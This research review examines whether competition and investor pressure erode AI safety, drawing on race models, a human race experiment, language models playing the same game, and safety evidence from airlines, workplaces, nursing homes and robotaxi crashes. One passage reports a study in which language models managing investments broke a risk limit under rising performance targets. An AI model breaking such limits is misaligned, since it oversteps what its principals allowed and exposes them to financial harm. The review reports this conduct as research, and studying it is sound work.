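If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The firms also race to disaster if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make the outcome worse, because a firm that can quickly detect a stop loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

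### How much comes from the contest

Gan's three-developer model quantifies how fast developers race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

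In a model with three AI developers, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

When the three developers race, they put half their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor, would maximise their combined payoff by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, nearly halting it. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, it could lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

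Gan separates two reasons for the difference. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other two bear the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each also gains from taking the prize away from the others, although the three together gain nothing from this. Both reasons affect how much safer an extra month must make the world before a developer will accept it:

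*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ measures how much a head start helps in the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain (one half). For three developers the total is about 0.083, so a month's delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard by that much. Under a common rule only the discount rate matters, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The hazard externality raises the requirement to 0.0075, and the contest adds another 0.075.

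The chance of catastrophe is harder to divide between the two causes because their effects multiply. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards supplies only 39 percent of the improvement. Gan's figure of 65 percent for the contest is the average of 91 and 39. The lower figure for the contest, 44 percent, comes from starting at a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, where the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

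Gan says these results describe a scenario and are not estimates of any company's behaviour or of the actual risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The contest had to be strong because discounting and the hazard externality could not produce that much speed by themselves. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no contest strength produces the assumed behaviour.

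The more robust result is that the risk of catastrophe tends to rise with the number of developers. With the model's other settings unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent for two developers, 75 percent for three and 81 percent for four or five.

### Restraint, openness and audits

If one of the three developers in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a rule holding all three to the same pace would achieve. The rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they might speed up when one developer slows slightly. The encouraging result about credible commitments in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model may therefore not hold in every market.

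Open publication does much better in its ideal form, where every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance all three at once. Each would therefore weigh the hazard from the whole industry against the gain to the whole industry, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't account for people who might misuse the published findings.

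Requiring more safety work helps, but developers offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, each would also raise its capability research to the remaining 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if there were also a common rule on speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would still speed up, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

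Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and concludes that it would not slow the race. Under the accord, six companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed. The conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions, since the accord does not change any developer's reward for speed. The model cannot measure whether auditors would find a dangerous fault and get it fixed, which is presumably what most supporters of audits hope for.

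### When competition pays for safety

Competition has nearly the opposite effect in Tsoy's model of businesses that build products on a supplier's AI model, where nobody can gain by launching early. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making its AI model safer, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. The businesses can add their own safety training, which makes accidents rarer, before they compete for customers. Each business bears the cost of its own accidents.

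A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly at its competitors' expense. The sales it takes from competitors are a reason to spend on safety that an industry acting as one company would not have. If five businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each business values a cut in its accident costs at 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the industry. The formulas also imply that each business ends up with 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

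In the same example, the businesses end up with more safety data than the industry prefers, but about 3 percent less than would be best for them and their customers combined. If the products are more alike (0.8), they end up with about 9 percent more than that combined best level. This measure of customers' benefit does not directly count harm to them from accidents.

Adding competitors can also lower safety spending, even when it stays above the level that maximises the industry's profit. Each business then sells less, so it gains less from every accident it avoids. In the example with moderately similar products, going from two businesses to five reduces the safety data each wants by 17 percent. Tsoy's result therefore does not imply that more competitors always make a market safer.

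The supplier may still spend too little on safety. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents, and each customer negotiates with it alone, even though customers together might be willing to pay for more safety work. Having enough customers can outweigh these problems, to the point where the supplier does all the safety work and its customers do none.

In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment, whether they apply to the supplier or to the finished products. Very strict standards can drive the supplier out of the market or lead businesses not to use AI. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers partly offset the effect of a safety requirement by racing faster.

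### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from different assumptions about who is harmed when something goes wrong. Tsoy's travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's bad advice and may lose customers to other agencies, so being safer than a competitor is an advantage. In the race models, a catastrophe ruins every developer, however careful, so a developer that spends more on safety protects its rivals as much as itself and gains no customers.

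The models also differ in what companies give up for safety. In Tsoy's model, businesses spend money on it. In the race models, developers give up time, or resources that could have saved time, and timing determines who wins. This difference has a large effect in Gan's calculation, where developers cut their research share from 50 to 0.33 percent when the prize no longer depends on arrival dates, although each still ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates.

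A real AI developer faces both situations at once. Customers notice when a model makes things up or deletes their files, so competition gives the developer a good reason to fix such faults. But customers cannot easily tell whether the developer skipped a month of tests for a rare and disastrous ability. Competition would therefore probably weaken mainly the slow tests for rare dangers that could harm everyone, while everyday reliability might well improve. A developer with an excellent record on ordinary faults could still be cutting the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk.

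Some safety measures fit neither kind of model well. An access check that stops an AI agent from reading a customer's private files protects that customer, so Tsoy's reasoning seems to apply. But that reasoning depends on companies losing customers who notice a missing check, and a business customer may never find out.

### Where an investor would fit

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Gan and Tsoy, each company is a single decision-maker. None includes a venture investor with separate aims, so their results are evidence about competition, not venture funding.

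Investors could still change some of the inputs to these models. A venture fund that makes most of its money from a few huge successes might push a company to care more about winning the prize and less about the value it would keep if it came second. In Gan's model, when the prize rises from half to three quarters of what developers stand to gain, they put as much computing power into capability research as they can, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 percent. If the prize makes up only a quarter, the chance falls to 49 percent. A fund that has to sell its shares within a few years might also make a company less patient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, less patience makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold.

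By contrast, an investor with equal stakes in all three of Gan's developers would not care which one won and would want the same slow pace as a common rule. To get it, the investor would need enough control over all three companies.

Nobody has measured how much real investors change any of these numbers. The models also assume that the people in charge work out their best response correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people actually behave in a simple two-player race.

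## Experiments on racing and risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and asked each to act on behalf of a company in a technology race. Of the 471, 340 finished.

### The game

Two strangers played each race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Races lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player whose company had moved the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.

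Players also earned more within each round by choosing Unsafe. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none, even if they had often chosen Unsafe.

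On average, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

### One short race

Suppose Ann and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Ben chooses Unsafe in the first round and Ann chooses Safe. Both choose Safe in the next three rounds, so Ben has 4.5 steps and Ann has 4. The fifth round turns out to be the last.

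If both choose Safe again, Ann loses and keeps about 5 units. If she switches to Unsafe while Ben stays with Safe, they tie at 5.5 steps. Ann has then chosen Unsafe in one of five rounds, so her chance of a setback is 12 percent and her expected earnings are 49 units.

If Ann chooses Safe, Ben will win whichever move he makes, so another Unsafe move would double his chance of a setback from 12 to 24 percent and lower his expected earnings from 94 to 82 units. But if he thinks Ann will try to catch up, Unsafe is better for him too, because it keeps him ahead.

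The table gives a player's expected earnings from each choice in that last round. The players who are level both chose Safe in all four earlier rounds.

| Position before the last round | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half a step behind | Safe 5, Unsafe 49 | Safe 4, Unsafe 6 |
| Level | Safe 55, Unsafe 94 | Safe 5, Unsafe 49 |
| Half a step ahead | Safe 94, Unsafe 82 | Safe 49, Unsafe 82 |

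Safe is the better choice only for a leader whose rival also chooses Safe. A player too far behind to catch up risks nothing by choosing Unsafe, because losers never suffer a setback. A real company can have an accident whether or not it is leading, so the game understates the risk of choosing Unsafe while behind.

### What the researchers predicted and what they found

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did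 so.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing early results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. But the researchers ran the groups at different times, and 69 percent of the members of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. A regression (a statistical method for estimating the effects of several factors at once) that adjusts for nationality shows no clear difference between the groups.

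People responded to danger much less than theory implies. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its standard settings, nearly everyone chooses Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, and almost nobody does at 90 percent. The model fits the real players best when behaviour in it is much more random than at those settings.

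Neither prediction was supported, so the researchers looked for other patterns. Their main regression estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with both players' previous moves and the gap between the players. It uses 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe, this coefficient multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

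After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). Being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of switching to 57 percent.

The paper takes its title from this effect of position, but the evidence for it is fragile. If the regression leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. The effect also depends on what the players have just done. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position.

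The researchers also ran a preregistered regression to test the prediction about risk appetite. In that regression, neither the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) nor the gap between the players (p = 0.064) was significant at the 5 percent level.

The researchers chose what to examine after seeing the data, whereas a preregistered test would have fixed the comparison beforehand. The p-value of 0.048 is for one of 35 estimates in the same set of regressions, not counting those for personal characteristics. With that many estimates, one or two would probably pass the significance threshold by chance.

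Even a much smaller p-value would not show that falling behind causes people to take risks. Players got ahead partly by choosing Unsafe, so leaders and followers already differed in how they played. Giving some players a random head start would separate the effect of position from those differences.

There is stronger evidence for the effect of the opponent's last move. The effect appears in every version of the main regression that includes that move as a variable, and people often copy their opponent's last move in other repeated games. If companies behave similarly, one developer's shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts they hadn't planned.

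### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the two-player game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played both sides of a race and received the current score, the maximum risk and the previous moves before each move.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

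Behavior differed more than these averages show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. People also varied much more than the models. An algorithm sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's games fell into all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two.

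The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players. The researchers also ran races between three, four or five copies of the two OpenAI models. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals rose, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of whether crowded races are more dangerous.

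Telling the models to play the most risk-loving executive instead of the most cautious one raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. The instructions a researcher writes can therefore largely determine whether a company simulated this way is cautious or reckless.

It is also unclear how well the seven models that played the game understood it. Pham and colleagues published test results only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17 percent of the time. The seven models may well have done better.

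### Leaders take risks too

Earlier experiments on tournaments suggest that the effect of falling behind depends on the kind of risk. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied pairs of players who chose between a safe and a risky strategy. The players mostly behaved as theory predicted, and their risk-taking depended on the size of any lead and on whether their gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When they do, a leader can protect the lead by copying the follower's gamble, but copying is less useful when the gambles are independent, because the leader's may fail while the follower's succeeds.

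*Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes an investment experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people could see how they ranked. Those who were behind moved towards assets with a small chance of an unusually large gain, while leaders moved towards assets with a small chance of an unusually large loss. Skipping a test for a rare but disastrous fault is closer to the leaders' choice, since it usually brings a modest gain and occasionally a catastrophe. Even a developer with a comfortable lead might therefore be tempted to skip such tests.

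*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that knew who was ahead after the first stage. It did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from teams that are behind.

### What the experiments leave out

Every participant in the 2026 race experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone. A setback cost only the winner's own money, so nobody outside the race could be hurt. People might be more careful if a stranger could lose money, or less careful because the loss would not be their own.

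The stakes were tiny, with Ann's decision in the last round worth about 89 pence and the total bonus capped at £5. Each player also decided alone, within two minutes. In a company, one person may find a fault, another decide whether to delay, and a board approve the release. More people can then object, but there are also more points at which someone may fail to pass on bad news.

None of these experiments includes an investor, but a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does include funders. Each month, six simulated developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, and four types of funder decide which developers to support. Some runs use language models to make these decisions, and others use fixed rules.

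Under the fixed rules, a venture capital fund scores a developer by multiplying its growth in market share by one minus its risk of an incident, along with a few other factors. If those other factors are equal, a developer that gains 4 percentage points of market share at a 30 percent risk scores 0.028, while one that gains 2 points at a 10 percent risk scores 0.018. The fund prefers the faster-growing, riskier developer because the researchers wrote the rule that way. Their main study varied whether developers could see the contents of the tests used to rank them, so it does not show whether venture funding changes safety budgets.

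### Testing investor pressure directly

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) comes closer to varying financial pressure itself. Eight language models ran simulated business tasks for 30 periods, with a performance target that rose every ten periods in one version and stayed fixed in an otherwise identical control.

In one task, eight models managed investments under a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. All of them obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. When the target rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, an average of 88 percent of their trades over the next ten periods broke the limit, compared with none in the control.

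In separate one-off cases, all eight models refused when a user openly asked them to exceed the limit. Two of them exceeded the limit more than 90 percent of the time when given only a target for returns. The results suggest that a target can cause violations that an open request would not, at least in language models. But the rising targets eventually became impossible to meet within the rules, whereas a company under pressure from investors can often meet its target by launching later.

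Researchers could use a similar design with people, and with an investor in place of the target. In one possible version, each small company has a manager and a tester. The manager decides whether to run a safety test that would delay the launch. Skipping it earns the company £2 but adds a 20 percent chance that a stranger loses £20, so the expected harm of £4 exceeds the gain. The researchers would randomly assign companies to three groups:

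- Companies with no investor receive all their money at the start.
- Companies with a silent investor receive the same money, but from a participant who owns shares and cannot contact the manager.
- Companies with an active investor have a participant who owns the same shares, sets a launch date and decides whether to pay for another round.

Managers would get the same share of the profit in every group. If they skip more tests with a silent investor than with no investor, they are probably acting on their own idea of what investors want. If they skip even more with an active investor, the further increase would come from the investor's demands and control over money. Half the companies in each group would have a rival, which would separate the effects of investors from those of competition.

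The researchers could also pay some investors only if their company ended up among the most valuable tenth, to imitate a venture fund's dependence on a few big successes. Managers could earn a small reward for accurately estimating the chance of a failure before they decide. If managers with investors gave lower estimates, the pressure would be changing what they believed about the danger as well as what they were willing to risk. The researchers could also record what testers tell their managers, to see whether bad news reaches them.

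Such an experiment would need about 390 companies in each group, or more than 3,000 people in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in skipped tests from 40 to 50 percent. Start-up founders would be especially useful participants because they would bring habits learned from real investors, but a few pounds would probably matter even less to them than to most people.

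## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Companies in older industries also weigh safety against money. In the United States, many must record accidents and injuries, and economists have matched these records with the companies' financial accounts. These studies mostly measure harm rather than skipped precautions, because companies seldom track what they spend on safety.

### Airlines in lean years

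Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She wanted to know whether an airline had more accidents after a year of low profits. An accident here means an event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. Her model has the form

*expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)*

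Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions in each year.

Rose estimated b at −0.97, which implies that an airline's accident rate falls by about 7 percent, say from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures, when its margin rises by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). The standard error is 0.54, so the estimate is not quite significant at the usual 5 percent level. The estimated effect is larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years.

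Good managers may both earn profits and prevent accidents, but the second comparison shows that lasting differences in management cannot be the whole explanation, because the same airline has a worse safety record after a poor financial year. Something that changes over time could still explain both. For example, an airline that expands quickly onto unfamiliar routes might lose money and have more accidents because of the expansion.

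The link seems strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or federal inspectors may watch them more closely. In data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines partly decide what to report as an incident, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts.

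BYU News describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, it was 7 percent less likely to have an accident. If that is right, the risk is highest when an airline is close to its target. In Rose's model, more profit always moves the accident rate in the same direction, so the model would miss this pattern.

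### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the accounts of 2,251 US companies with injury records from about 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at a given workplace rose by 5.6 percent the next year. Injuries were unrelated to the company's later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

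They then used three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

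In each test, injuries fell at companies that gained cash, or rose at those that lost it, compared with similar workplaces. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow corresponded to a change in injuries of between 8 and 12 percent. Each test has a weakness. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and in the credit test the two groups already had different injury trends. The tax result is no longer significant in one of two models when the researchers match workplaces within the same industry. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that any one of the results could have other explanations, but argue that no single alternative easily accounts for all three.

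They also estimate, with heavy caveats, that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. Companies therefore have a financial reason to prevent injuries, yet a shortage of cash still seems to weaken their efforts. Accidents that hurt people outside the company don't raise its wage bill, so a company under the same pressure might make deeper cuts to the precautions that protect outsiders.

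Lenders can also apply pressure directly, because they usually gain some power over how a company is run when it breaks a condition of its loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after such a breach, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Of these studies, it comes closest to showing that funders can make a company less safe by using their control. But companies that break loan conditions are often in trouble already, and it is hard to separate the effect of the lender's demands from that of the company's existing problems.

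More money does not always improve safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined how changes in world metal prices affected safety at US metal mines. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules, whereas changes that only gave a mine more cash reduced injuries. When metal is expensive, the output lost to each hour of precautions is worth more, and in mining this effect outweighed the benefit of having more cash.

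### Just meeting a forecast

Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast. eBay's fell 22 percent when its results for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether companies that barely meet the forecast have more injuries.

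*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, describes a study of 35,350 yearly records of workplaces at 868 companies. Injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher when a company met or barely beat its earnings forecast. OHS Insider, a trade publication, gives the rates as one injured worker in 24 at these companies and one in 27 at others. Companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably had fewer injuries than those that just reached it. The pattern resembles Madsen's result for airlines.

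*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the two researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that managers cut spending on training and oversight, and that employees work faster or longer. Among these companies, injuries were more common where output per employee was up or discretionary spending was down. The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can jeopardise.

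Companies that narrowly beat a forecast are not a random sample, though. A late surge of orders could push a company's earnings just above the forecast and overwork its staff without anyone trading safety for the share price. The three cases where the link is weaker count somewhat against this explanation, but a union might protect workers from a surge of orders as well as from managers trying to meet a forecast.

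Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially when their own governance is weak. Managers of these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore improve safety by asking about injuries, even if managers later compromise it to meet the same analysts' forecasts.

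### When private equity takes over

Private equity funds buy companies, typically with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Unlike venture capital funds, they mostly buy established businesses and take full control.

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. Before the buyouts there were 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.7 to 1.0, or 11 to 15 percent, relative to the other workplaces. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

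Government inspectors also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the drop in reported injuries was not just underreporting. Closing the most dangerous sites is also unlikely to explain the drop, because jobs disappeared mainly from the safer workplaces. The funds may have chosen companies whose safety was about to improve, which is harder to rule out, although injury trends before the buyouts were similar in both groups.

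Deaths among short-stay patients at US nursing homes rose after private equity funds bought the homes, according to *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses data on 4.2 million patients between 2000 and 2017, when the funds bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes. The share of patients who died during their stay or within 90 days of it rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2 percent of the average rate. The homes also began admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

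To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients usually choose a home nearby. Of the patients who lived relatively close to a home owned by private equity, 24 percent went to one, compared with 4 percent of those who lived relatively far away. The two groups were otherwise very similar. To simplify the calculation, suppose the death rate was 0.4 percentage points higher in the first group. If living nearby affects survival only through the choice of home, the extra deaths must come from the additional 20 percent who went to a private equity home, so their risk would have risen by 2 percentage points (0.4 / 0.2). The full calculation also gives about 2 points, or 11 percent of the average death rate.

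The difference between 2 and 11 percent depends on that assumption about distance. The method corrects for which patients go to which homes, but only partly for which homes the funds buy. The homes they bought already tended to be larger, urban and more profitable. The researchers found no sign that these homes were already getting worse, but they don't claim that buying a randomly chosen home would have the same effect.

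### Why ownership can push safety either way

Buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw associate with more injuries. Injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt. But a buyout also frees a listed company from quarterly forecasts. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that earnings were sometimes explicitly projected to fall for the first two years, to pay for improvements that would bring growth later. Other executives described collecting much more data on daily operations, sometimes including injuries. Companies that were already private had no such forecasts to meet, and their injury rates did not change after a buyout, though the sample was small.

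The effect of financial pressure on safety may also depend heavily on whether the owner pays for the harm. An injury to a warehouse worker stops production and may lead to an inspection or a lawsuit. Injuries also seem to have affected the funds' own profits, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

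Nursing homes get about three quarters of their revenue from the government, and patients tend to pick a nearby home and respond little to published quality ratings. After private equity firms bought homes, nursing assistants worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient, and quality fell most at homes that relied heavily on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. However, the homes added registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the highest-risk patients. The pursuit of profit could therefore raise deaths in nursing homes even if it reduces injuries in warehouses.

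Competition for patients may improve safety. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse availability in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. This fits Tsoy's model, in which competition improves safety if customers reward safety.

None of these studies covers venture-backed companies, and their methods would be hard to apply to such companies. Young private companies publish few accounts and have no analysts' forecasts to meet. They are also small, and Cohn and colleagues left workplaces with fewer than 100 employees out of their main analysis because a single injury changes the injury rate so much.

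### Uber's fatal test crash

Official investigations of single accidents can show what happened inside a company, which these statistics cannot. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

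The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation and to rely instead on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

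The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed to the crash, and traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona as a contributing factor. According to Streetsblog California (2019), Uber's team had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

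Cutting the second operator is the clearest case of Uber removing a safeguard. It saved wages, but Uber may also have believed that one attentive person was enough. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention investors or rivals, but the New York Times reported soon after the crash that the test team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year and to impress senior executives. Uber was then a private company with venture investors, and it was competing with Waymo, Google's sister company. The deadline could have come from investor pressure, from competition, or from managers who wanted a success.

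### Cruise's crash and its aftermath

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator deciding whether a system may stay on the road relies on the company to describe its failures accurately, so a misleading report can defeat the purpose of a release approval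 as much as skipping the approval would.

A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them. People inside the company told The New York Times that chief executive Kyle Vogt had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo. Their account is evidence of the company's priorities, but not that competition caused the false report, since a company with no rivals might also have wanted to hide such an accident. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

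### What carries over to AI

A shortage of cash is probably not the main danger at the leading AI developers, since Anthropic has large cash reserves and Google and Meta have other businesses. The evidence on airlines and debt applies better to a small developer that is running out of money. The mining study fits the leaders better because they are selling into a boom, which makes every week of delay expensive. Mines became more dangerous when prices were high, even though they had plenty of cash.

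The work on forecasts has also become more relevant because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly and analysts can forecast its earnings. A private developer may face similar pressure as it nears a milestone that decides its next round of funding. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at AI companies, but if it does, the riskiest releases would be those that could lift a company just past its target. A developer far ahead of its target, or too far behind to reach it, would have less reason to hurry.

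The size of these effects is harder to apply to AI companies. Most of the estimates lie between 5 and 15 percent, in industries where inspectors, insurers, unions and courts already set a minimum level of care. AI developers work under newer and less extensive rules, so financial pressure might affect them more. But many of their employees joined because they worry about the risks of AI, and they may resist that pressure in ways that warehouse workers cannot.

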